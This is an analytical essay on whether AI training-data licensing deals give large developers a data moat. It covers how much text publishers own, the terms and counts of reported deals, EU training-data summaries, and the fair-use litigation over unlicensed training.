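Sag writes that training data is valuable in bulk, but any one book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so no price for it would be worth the trouble of negotiating. A deal makes sense only when one seller controls a very large collection, as Condé Nast does with The New Yorker, Vogue and Wired. Few such sellers exist, and the largest technology companies already own some of them. Nobody actively manages the rights to most other work.

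Sag doubts that a collective licence would solve this. ASCAP, the songwriters' organisation, knows which songs get played, yet it pays nothing to members who have earned too little to justify sending the money. Nobody can trace which documents shaped a model's answer, so a similar body for text would have to split its income equally among everyone whose writing was in a corpus, and most shares would be smaller than the cost of sending them. The Internet Licensing Collective's Yahoo deal avoids this problem because the payment is for live access.

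### How much text publishers have

Sag and Peter Yu, another copyright scholar, calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. That works out to 47.5 million tokens a year, or about 130 articles of 800 words every day.

Suppose an AI company buys 30 years of archives from each of 50 publishers as productive as the Times. At 47.5 million tokens per publisher per year, it would get about 71 billion tokens, which is less than 0.5% of Llama 3's corpus.

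The figure of 50 publishers is an assumption, but the German archive behind Soofi S is about as big as their combined archives would be. At 300 words each, its 193 million articles would come to roughly 72 billion tokens if they were in English, and somewhat more in German. News agencies publish more than newspapers. Agence France-Presse (AFP) publishes around 2,300 articles a day in six languages, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI teams up with AFP for news integration*. If those articles also average 300 words, AFP produces about 315 million tokens a year, and 50 agencies of its size with 30-year archives would have text equal to 3% of Llama 3's corpus. Many of those articles would probably be translations of one another.

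Corpora have also grown since Llama 3. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from August 2026, on more than 20 trillion tokens (Nvidia, *Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B*, 2026). The 50 newspaper archives would be about 0.36% of that.

Sag adds that even 316,000 years of the Times would lack the diversity of text that a general-purpose model needs. Newspapers print little program code, for example, and few worked chemistry problems.

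### What a small share can still do

A token count weights all text equally, but developers repeat the text they rate highly, as the Soofi S team did with its best web pages. If a company repeated the 71 billion newspaper tokens ten times, they would make up about 4.5% of the training text. Repetition would be most worthwhile for archive material the open web lacks, such as a paywalled investigation that no other outlet covered. Sag allows that the Times may be the "cherry on top", but adds that "a handful of cherries does not make a sundae".

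The Soofi S team dropped its German newspaper archive from the second training phase, which suggests that the benefit of newspaper text is modest, though this is one team's judgement about one archive.

Meta's plans suggest that licensing could matter more. Maxwell Pritt (2025), a lawyer for authors suing the company, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that Meta had at one point planned to license as much as 20% of Llama 4's text. If Llama 4's text corpus were no bigger than Llama 3's, that would be up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 63,000 years of the Times. Newspapers could not have supplied that much, so either Meta had much larger sellers in mind or the plan was unrealistic. Pritt says Meta's licensing has remained limited.

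Pritt cites Meta's plan, along with Microsoft's deal with the book publisher HarperCollins and Amazon's with the Times, as proof that large-scale licensing is feasible. Stratton (2025) argues the same in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*. Sag can accept that publishers are willing to sell, because the scale argument is about how little text they own. But Meta's plan suggests that licensed text of all kinds could fill a much bigger share of a corpus than news can, so the arithmetic applies more to publishers than to licensing in general.

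### Where open-weight developers get their text

Open-data developers are nearly confined to the free web, but companies that publish only the weights have several other sources of training data. Proponents of the moat argument often describe developers of open models as if they had only the free web.

Meta downloaded pirated books from shadow libraries, including Library Genesis, and trained its Llama models on them, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 opinion in Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit by a group of authors. Chhabria still ruled for Meta on fair use. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, had also taken books from shadow libraries. An open-data developer could not have done what Meta did, because publishing the corpus would have meant republishing the books.

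Some open-weight developers buy licences. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which EU law requires, declares commercial licences with rights holders for text and images. The company also obtained private datasets from other third parties. It does not name the sellers or disclose the prices. Its licences show that a developer can buy text and still publish its weights, but Thinking Machines is not a typical small developer, so they don't show that a university team could afford to do the same.

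Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, also pays for content. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, declares "data access agreements" with rights holders for datasets that are not public. Mistral's best-known news deal, announced in January 2025, instead lets its assistant, Le Chat, use AFP's newswire to help answer questions. Mistral will not train its models on AFP's text articles, according to International Business Times' *Mistral AI is a European competitor to American giants*. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described the agency's content as a module that "can be disconnected" when the contract ends. The deal is for live access, as a growing share of news deals now are, so it is not evidence that open-weight developers are buying news archives for training.

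Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a cheaper way to benefit from text that someone else paid for. Thinking Machines began Inkling's later training with examples written by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Developers can also distill closed models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho estimates that MiniMax's alleged 10 million exchanges with Claude may have produced 100 billion tokens. That is more text than the 50 newspaper archives hold, and all of it would be a strong model's worked answers. Ho notes that much less can be enough, since developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens.

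If the teacher learned from licensed text, some of the value of that licence passes to the student, but how much depends on what the student needs to learn. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a test of competition mathematics, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models, which learned from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. An archive of news or books would be most likely to help with those tasks, so distillation is a poorer substitute for publishers' text than for reasoning exercises.

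Synthetic text is now free in very large quantities. Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that Nvidia released a synthetic pretraining corpus of nearly 10 trillion tokens under an open licence in December 2025. That is two-thirds the size of Llama 3's corpus and about 140 times the size of the 50 newspaper archives. Radsch objected that good synthetic text requires a strong model, which small developers lack, but they can now download Nvidia's corpus or use Kimi K2.5 to write exercises instead of building such a model. However, a model cannot report events that happened after its training, so someone still has to supply new reporting.

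Outsiders know the least about Chinese developers, which are the most important to this comparison. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, collects the EU training summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the lab could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. It still has none from Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models are among the strongest with open weights, so nobody outside those companies can say whether they have paid for publishers' text.

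### Inputs that may separate firms more

The same summaries, which come from the companies themselves, give a rough picture of what closed developers use besides the web and publishers' archives. The table below compares two closed models with two open-weight ones.

| Declared input | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Grok 4.5 (closed) | Inkling (open weights) | Ministral 3 8B (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
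| Content from rights holders | Partnerships, including non-public archives | Commercial licences | Commercial licences | Data access agreements |
| Users' conversations | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, from Grok | No | Yes |
| Specially made human data | Tasks created with experienced professionals | Data made by xAI and third parties | Specialist datasets from vendors and experts | Human-curated datasets from third parties |
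| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four companies have some arrangement with rights holders, so the row on these arrangements does little to distinguish closed models from open ones. The amounts of data could still differ enormously without showing up on the form, which has no field for the number of tokens from each source.

Developers use expert-written tasks in later training, where a small amount of text can change a model a good deal. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes working with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. A law firm's website might show a finished contract, but a task written by a lawyer can include the client's request, the documents and a guide to marking the answer. The open web has little material like this. A developer can commission it from specialists, as Thinking Machines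 did, but each task takes skilled labour.

User conversations are harder to buy, and a developer receives none from people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Mistral still has conversations to learn from because it also runs its own services, while Thinking Machines declared none for its first model.

Platforms that AI companies own are a third source. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI lists social media posts and videos among its training material and says it leaves out posts by X users who have opted out. YouTube gives Google a similar advantage.

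Books are different because anyone can buy them. According to Judge Alsup's ruling, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, not counting the labour of cutting and scanning them. A mid-sized open-weight company could do the same on a smaller scale. An open-data developer could also buy the books but could not publish the scans.

Too few spending figures are public to rank these inputs. The EU form has no field for cost, and News Corp's reported $50 million a year from OpenAI is one of the few known prices for any of them. The argument that expert tasks and user records matter more than news therefore depends on how hard they are to replace. The AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI's Astra summary a D+ for usefulness, and the lab's August review found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled.

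If user records and owned platforms give closed companies a lasting lead, Peukert and Radsch would be right that data concentrates power. But changing newspaper contracts would do little to fix this, because opening every publisher's archive to all buyers would not give other developers access to ChatGPT's conversation logs.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

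The May figure predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

The lag is longer on some skills. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on a separate index of hacking ability, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can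 tune a model to public questions, so the private figure may be closer to what users experience.

### Why the lag is not a measure of data

Closed and open-weight developers differ in more than their corpora, and the biggest difference is computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, combined. Most of an AI company's computing budget goes to experiments, so a richer company can test more ideas before it commits to a large training run. It can also hire more easily. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

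Individual models show that neither a huge computing budget nor an exclusive platform guarantees a lead in capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about eleven times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The two models scored 150.0 and 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, though Moonshot had the advantage of working five months later, when more was known about how to build such models. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored 147.4, even though xAI could train on posts from X. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but an error would have to be very large to make Grok 4 look efficient.

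Company policy also affects the lag. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and Meta has wavered between open and closed releases. If Google published the weights of its strongest model, the lag would shrink at once without any change to training corpora.

Kelly's count of licensing agreements rose from almost none in mid-2023 to 99 by September 2026. If those deals were the main cause of the gap, the gap should have widened markedly as they accumulated, but Epoch AI's estimate rose only from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. This is weak evidence, because distillation may have passed some of the benefit to open-weight developers, and a few of them bought licences of their own. Only experiments that train the same model with and without a body of text can separate its effect from other factors.

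None of these lags describes open-data models, whose developers can't use pirated books or private archives if they want to publish all their training data. Xu and colleagues accept that these models trail open-weight ones. But the difference can be small between models of the same size. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3, a model from AI2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. AI2's training methods included distillation, so part of that result may come from text outside Olmo 3's own corpus.

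## What the known deals buy, and who signs them

The contracts create a data moat only if they give the buyer training rights and keep rivals from getting the same text. Buyers and sellers rarely publish the contracts, so the evidence comes from company filings, press reports and lists that researchers compile from both.

### Terms of the best-known deals

Quartz, a business news site, collected many of the reported prices, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas recorded the terms of 24 large deals, including whether each was exclusive. The most recent deals appear in Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026), and Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026). In the table, "listed" means that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include the deal in their survey of training data but do not quote the contract.

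| Buyer | Seller | Date | Reported price | Training rights? | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reddit | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Yes, and search | No |
| OpenAI | News Corp | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Listed | Marked exclusive, but Meta bought later |
| OpenAI | Reddit | May 2024 | Undisclosed | Unclear | No |
| Microsoft | Taylor & Francis (academic publisher) | By 2024 | About $10 million at first | Listed | No |
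| Unnamed technology companies | Wiley (academic publisher) | From 2024 | $23 million, then $21 million | Listed | No |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | November 2024 | $5,000 per book, split with the author | Yes | No |
| Amazon | The New York Times | 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Yes, and summaries | No |
| Meta | News Corp | Reported March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Unclear | No |
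| OpenAI | Publishers of the Times of India and the Indian Express | 2026 | About $5 million and $3 million a year | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Associated Press | Reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | None reported | No |
| Meta | Condé Nast | Reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | Unclear | No |

The HarperCollins deal is the most straightforward purchase of training rights. Microsoft pays for each non-fiction title, and the contract limits how much of a book the model may reproduce word for word. Amazon's contract with the Times covers training and also lets Alexa summarise Times articles.

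Anthropic bought something much narrower from the Associated Press. On election night, 3 November 2026, people who asked its assistant Claude for the latest polls got current figures credited to the agency. Adweek, which broke the story, mentioned only polling data, not a licence for the agency's archive or election results.

Meta's contracts are harder to classify. Davies writes that Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., to incorporate their content into its Llama model. That could mean training on the articles or fetching them to answer questions. Jon Roberts, an executive at People Inc., called the company's contract a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which describes the payment terms but not how Meta uses the text.

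At these prices, a small developer could not copy OpenAI's purchases. Besides the deals in the table, Quartz reports about $13 million a year for Axel Springer and $5 million to $10 million for the Financial Times, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at $16 million or more. With News Corp and the two Indian groups, the total is $92 million to $97 million a year for six sellers. Nobody has reported a price for most of OpenAI's other deals.

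Small buyers can more easily afford a price per book, because they can order fewer books. At HarperCollins's rate, 200 titles would cost $1 million. But HarperCollins agreed to that rate with Microsoft and may not offer a startup the same terms.

### Why the totals differ

Rob Kelly, who used to sell magazine archives to database companies, has kept the longest-running public count of AI deals since January 2023. In Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), Kelly counted 91 deals by June 2026, using press releases and news reports. News publishers signed 48 of them, music and audio companies 16, and image and video companies 12. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. By late September the total was 99. Eight new deals in about three months is roughly 30 a year, close to the 28 Kelly counted for 2024, although Kelly describes the market as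 accelerating.

Other counts from public sources are similar. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 deals, and OpenAI was again the buyer in 24. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026), which focuses on professional information, included more than 90 by June 2026.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) gives a total about three times as high, "approximately 280" by April 2026, probably mainly because it counts agreements between AI companies and owners of any intellectual property. The consultancy WPI Economics, using a similarly broad scope, found 274 deals by early 2026 for the British record industry's trade body, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*. Some of those deals covered software for identifying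 songs or managing rights rather than language-model training. Jurcys and Fenwick may have used a different list. Their footnote cites a February 2025 page from CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, which could support a total for April 2026 only if CREATe had updated it.

Trackers also have to decide what counts as one deal. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works* reports that ProRata has agreements covering more than 500 publications and other rights holders, some of them through a single framework negotiated by a trade association. Counting each publication separately would put ProRata alone far above 280. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include very different transactions among their 24 documented deals, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, a free image dataset and Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of a stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

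The narrower counts are more useful for text. In all of them, news publishers are the most common sellers and OpenAI is the most frequent buyer. They contain much less information about deal values. Jia and colleagues found an amount for only 16 of their 73 deals. Those 16 deals totaled $677.3 million, and News Corp's contract with OpenAI accounted for more than a third of that.

### Publishers usually sell more than once

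Several sellers have licensed content to more than one AI developer, which gives little support to García and Peukert's worry that exclusive contracts would lock text away from rivals. The Associated Press has sold to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The New York Times licensed content to Google and then to Amazon. Condé Nast sold to OpenAI before Meta, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha signed with Google shortly before OpenAI. Kelly counts five deals for Reddit and seven for the picture agency Shutterstock.

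Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark only one publisher's licence as exclusive, News Corp's with OpenAI, and use it as their example of a buyer paying extra for exclusivity. Less than two years after that deal, News Corp sold its content to Meta as well. The exclusivity may have covered only a limited period or a particular use, or the entry may be a mistake. The prices aren't evidence of a large premium either. Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year, which is what OpenAI pays on average. If OpenAI had paid heavily to be the only buyer, a non-exclusive licence for the same newspapers should have cost Meta less, although Meta may actually pay less than the maximum.

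News Corp had good reason to sell again. In the quarter that Ehsan reports, it had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million. The two contracts bring in at most about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 1% of revenue. But delivering the same articles to a second customer costs very little, and Kelly told The Media Copilot that this kind of income is nearly all profit. If so, the contracts' pre-tax profit could equal more than a tenth of News Corp's net income. A publisher in that position will turn away a second buyer only if the first pays it to, and OpenAI would have had to offer tens of millions of dollars a year to keep Meta out.

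Kelly counts six deals for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Anyone, including an open-data developer, can already download Wikipedia's articles at no charge and reuse them under a free licence, so the buyers are presumably paying for fast and reliable delivery, as Sag argued about Reddit.

Even with non-exclusive contracts, a few large companies could all buy the same text while everyone else goes without. OpenAI and Meta would then have an advantage over a university team, but not over each other. Whether this has happened depends on who the buyers are.

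### Most buyers are large, at least in public

Every named buyer in the table is either one of the largest technology companies or one of the two best-known AI startups. Kelly's figures suggest that Microsoft and Meta have about 13 deals each, which together with OpenAI's would make up around half of the 91. Jia and colleagues found that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the AI search company Perplexity were the buyers in more than 40% of the deals they studied.

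Perplexity is the most active of the smaller buyers. In 2025 it licensed articles from Gannett, which owns USA Today and more than 200 local newspapers, for use in its web browser. It has also bought from Le Monde. But like ProRata, it mainly buys text to answer questions with. The known cases of a smaller developer buying text for training are Soofi S and Thinking Machines, both already described, and neither purchase became public through a press release about a deal.

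This is a problem for all the counts. A reporter will write about The New York Times and Amazon, but probably not about a 12-person company that buys a trade magazine's archive, so public lists make the market look more concentrated than it is. A possible example is Bielik, an open-weight Polish model from SpeakLeash. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* includes a table of EU training summaries that records commercially licensed data for Bielik. The entry needs checking, because Maynard had earlier written that Bielik's developers reported no commercial licences.

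The evidence is stronger on the sellers' side, where small publishers have had trouble getting deals. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog on academic publishing, noted in October that early licences for scholarly text had been out of reach for small and medium-sized publishers. The market has widened since then. According to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*, the association expected the number of book and journal publishers active in licensing almost to double in 2026 and to include every major academic publisher. That forecast covers major academic publishers better than small ones. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position, because they lack the lawyers that large publishers have, and they can't settle for being found by readers, which is mostly what small publishers want.

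Large companies have reasons to pay for data that small developers may not share, so the size of the buyers does not prove that price keeps small developers out. One reason is the risk of a lawsuit. Folha dropped its case against OpenAI when the two signed their agreement, and Jia and colleagues link four of their 73 deals to litigation. USA Today's owner, which has sold content to Meta and Perplexity, is suing OpenAI, so a company with a large legal budget and a well-known product has reason to prefer a contract. Kelly suggests that OpenAI signs so many deals partly to lower this risk and build goodwill among publishers, and partly because it sees the content as protection against competitors. A small developer is a less attractive target for a lawsuit and may feel less pressure to pay.

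### Newer deals buy answers more than training

Kelly's numbers suggest that training rights have become less central to large companies' contracts, and so that these companies are not buying text mainly to build better models. Deals that provide live access or credit the source rose from 2 of 12 in 2023 to 11 of 28 in 2024. In 2025 there were 18 such deals, at least two-thirds of the year's total, which was lower than in 2024. For 2026, Kelly projected 34 of 36.

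Training has become less prominent in these deals but has not disappeared. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that it was now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. The two sets of figures overlap because one contract can cover both uses, as Amazon's with the Times does. A company may also announce the links and credits that readers will see but leave out a training clause that might annoy them. The shift is therefore clearer in companies' announcements than in their contracts.

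The UK Publishers Association describes licences for retrieval as a meaningful and growing part of the book and journal market, where training deals had begun to appear by 2023. Reddit's first contracts ran for two to three years, according to its IPO filings. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has since discussed a new structure with Google and OpenAI in which Reddit earns more as its posts become more valuable to AI answers. Yelp's recent deal gives OpenAI a connection to Yelp's business as well as its text, including a button that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote inside the answer.

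In August 2026, according to Ehsan, media executives said Anthropic believed that fair use covered its use of publishers' content and that it had no plans for licensing deals. Three months later it paid for election polls. The purchase is consistent with its view of fair use, which might excuse copying an old article for training but cannot give the company a poll that the Associated Press has not yet released. Meta also needs current information. It is taking its AI assistant, Muse, to new countries, and Davies notes that users in each one ask about local news, sport and politics.

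When a deal buys live access, rivals without such a deal lack current information. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop can use its full ability to reason and write, but on election night the model has no polling figures unless somebody connects it to a source. A company that builds a product on the model could buy a feed or use a shared licence such as the one Yahoo bought. The model's developer may never need either, because the people who run the model decide which sources to connect.

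The older training deals could still matter, because a developer can train later models on the same text if the contract allows it. Even if every new contract covered only live access, the advantage from earlier ones would fade slowly.

### Deals that nobody announces

Public counts miss an unknown number of contracts. Kelly reports an estimate by JC Cangilla, who used to make content deals for Meta, that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. With 91 public deals, that would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private ones. This is one person's guess, and most of those deals might be small.

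Sellers' accounts are firmer evidence. Quartz reports that Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, signed an initial $10 million agreement with Microsoft but expected more than $75 million in AI-related revenue that year. Unless Microsoft paid far more after that agreement, most of the expected revenue was from other contracts. Shutterstock expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also found that the homework-help company Chegg earned $11 million in half a year from AI partners it did not name, for a library of questions with expert answers. That library is closer than a newspaper archive to the worked exercises developers use in later training, so unannounced deals may include some of the most useful text.

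Public accounts of Wiley's deals do not always name the buyer. Quartz describes the buyer in the first $23 million agreement as undisclosed. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, citing a document that Wiley sent to its shareholders, name Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity as buyers. But Kelly wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had never publicly disclosed a deal, and reported that one data seller believed the company had paid for content privately.

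Anthropic's EU training summary for Claude Opus 5 supports that belief. In July 2026, months before the Associated Press deal, the company reported having commercial licences with rights holders for text and images, but named no seller. Its general notice on training also says it uses datasets bought or obtained through agreements with other organisations. So at least one closed developer was training on licensed text while it had no public deal for trackers to record.

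### What closed developers disclose

EU law requires these summaries, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". Developers give less detail on licensed data than on some other sources, as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out when the form was published. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes for the size of the whole corpus: under a billion tokens, up to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer then states whether it has commercial licences and what kinds of content they cover.

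Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that companies with very different amounts of licensed text can give the same answers. If one company trained on 30 trillion tokens and licensed a third of them, while another trained on 12 trillion and licensed a single newspaper, both would tick the box for the largest size range and answer "yes" to the question on licences. Nobody audits the answers. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for a missing or inadequate summary, but companies don't have to disclose how much text they license, because the form doesn't ask.

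OpenAI, the largest buyer, chose "other" on the question about licences for GPT-6 Astra. It said that its partnerships "may include" the right to display content to users, access to archives that are not public, or both, and that it doesn't sign partnerships solely to get public data. An outsider can't tell from the form whether News Corp's archive helped train the model. Maynard's table shows "yes" for the earlier GPT-5.5, so OpenAI may have changed its answer, or Maynard may have simplified it. Meta answered "yes" in its summary for Muse Spark but gave no names. On its website, Meta says only that it buys or licenses some datasets, including content from partners. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources for Gemini 3 Pro.

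The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a voluntary survey that scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), published in December, added questions on the five main sources of each type of training data and on how companies paid for licensed text. Full answers would show, for example, whether any newspaper was among OpenAI's top five licensed sources.

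The companies mostly did not give them. The average score for the 13 companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. Part of the fall comes from harder new questions, but cooperation also dropped. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports on its web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

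Companies that publish their model weights varied widely in how open they were about data. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The AI Accountability Lab sees a similar split in the EU summaries. It grades them for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Apertus, whose whole corpus is public, got an A and an A+. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both measures, and Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each got a C and a D+.

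The developers that disclose the most about their training data have generally bought the least of it. Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 both report no commercial licences, so readers cannot learn from their thorough summaries what a purchased archive adds to a model. Soofi S and Bria are exceptions. Bria reported up to 19.2 billion tokens of text and 479 million images for a model that, according to Maynard, it trained entirely on licensed images.

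## Whether the deals raise legal costs for smaller developers

A licensing deal can raise legal costs for a small developer that never signs one. In the United States, unlicensed training depends on fair use, and judges may treat other companies' contracts as evidence against that defence. Lemley and Noti-Victor, law professors at Stanford and Yeshiva University, developed this idea in an essay for the ProMarket symposium. They call it "anticompetitive acquiescence", in which a large company accepts a cost it could have fought and comes out ahead because it hurts smaller rivals more.

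### How one company's contract weakens another's defence

Nobody disputes that developers copy whole works, often billions of them, when they train models, so much depends on the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Judges traditionally asked whether the copy took sales from the original. That test favours AI companies because a model's answers rarely come close to the wording of any one article or book. Courts increasingly also count the unpaid licence fee as harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing.

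Lemley and Noti-Victor point out that there was no market for training licences when the first lawsuits began in 2022. OpenAI, Amazon and others have since created one by signing contracts. A judge could conclude from those contracts that training text has a price, and that anyone who copied it for free deprived the owner of payment. This would apply to startups as well as OpenAI. But OpenAI trained its early models without paying and can now afford the fees, while a company founded next year would have to buy licences before it had any customers or rely on a weaker defence. Lemley and Noti-Victor add that extra legal risk can hold a rival back even if the rival never pays a fee.

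They compare this to music streaming. For almost a decade, the established services did not object to paying a royalty that they arguably did not owe. Congress then passed the Music Modernization Act, which made the payment compulsory for everyone, and hardly anyone objected.

Rights holders already use the AI deals as the theory predicts. *The AI reckoning for publishers and platforms* (2025), from the online publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, describes each new licensing deal as a demonstration of the fourth fair use factor. The Copyright Clearance Center argues that regular deals and collective licences will make it harder for AI companies to prove that no licensing market exists. The Copyright Alliance's brief in the New York lawsuits cites OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer as evidence against OpenAI.

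It is harder to show that the companies intend this effect. Lemley and Noti-Victor rely on the puzzling fact that the companies are paying owners who have not sued while fighting more than 40 lawsuits, even though each payment weakens their defence in cases where much more money is at stake. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work infringed, which could in theory add up to trillions of dollars, but Lemley and Noti-Victor consider such a total essentially impossible because owners have registered far too few works.

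Using licensing deals to raise startups' legal costs would be dangerous for the companies supposedly doing it, because they could owe large damages themselves. The News Corp archive is a tiny part of OpenAI's corpus, so if OpenAI lost its fair use defence, it could owe damages for almost everything else and would need permission again for later models. OpenAI's EU training summary is also vague about its partnerships, whereas a company trying to establish a market in training rights would probably describe them plainly.

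Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that AI companies may sign these deals for ordinary reasons, since the law is unsettled and businesses often pay to avoid uncertainty. They suggest that harm to competitors may be just an added benefit for the companies that sign. For a startup, the motive matters less than whether judges consider the fees when deciding fair use.

### Why counting the fees is circular

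Sag argues that counting the fees is circular, an old complaint among copyright scholars that Lemley has also made. An owner loses a licence fee only if the copier needed a licence, and the copier needed one only if the use was not fair. Counting the lost fee therefore assumes the use was not fair, which is what the court must decide. If publishers began selling licences to quote novels in book reviews, and a few cautious newspapers bought them, every other reviewer who quoted a novel would appear to be harming a market, although reviewing had not changed.

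The federal appeals court in New York has at times accepted this objection. It has held that copyright owners cannot block parody or news reporting by offering licences for them. In the Google Books case, over Google's scanning of books to make them searchable, a judge rejected a settlement that would have set up a licensing scheme. Google later won on fair use, and the appeals court was not persuaded that a licensing market for such uses existed or could exist.

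The same court did count lost licence fees in a 1994 ruling on scientists at the oil company Texaco, who had photocopied journal articles for their files. The Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for such copies, which helped the publishers win, although a dissenting judge called the reasoning circular. Texaco's scientists used the articles much as any subscriber would, whereas Google had turned the books into a search tool. Licensing deals should therefore matter less when a use does something new with the work, as AI companies argue training does.

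Lemley discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI, an image-model company, in some of the pending cases, and that he has represented Meta in others. All three would benefit if judges accepted this argument and ignored the licensing market. Noti-Victor reports no conflicts. Two federal judges in California accepted the objection in June 2025, so it does not depend on Lemley's word.

### Bartz, Kadrey and the $1.5 billion settlement

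In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors argued that Anthropic had undercut an emerging market for training licences. Judge Alsup answered that even if such a market developed, the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. He held that training on their books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but he did not excuse the library of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept.

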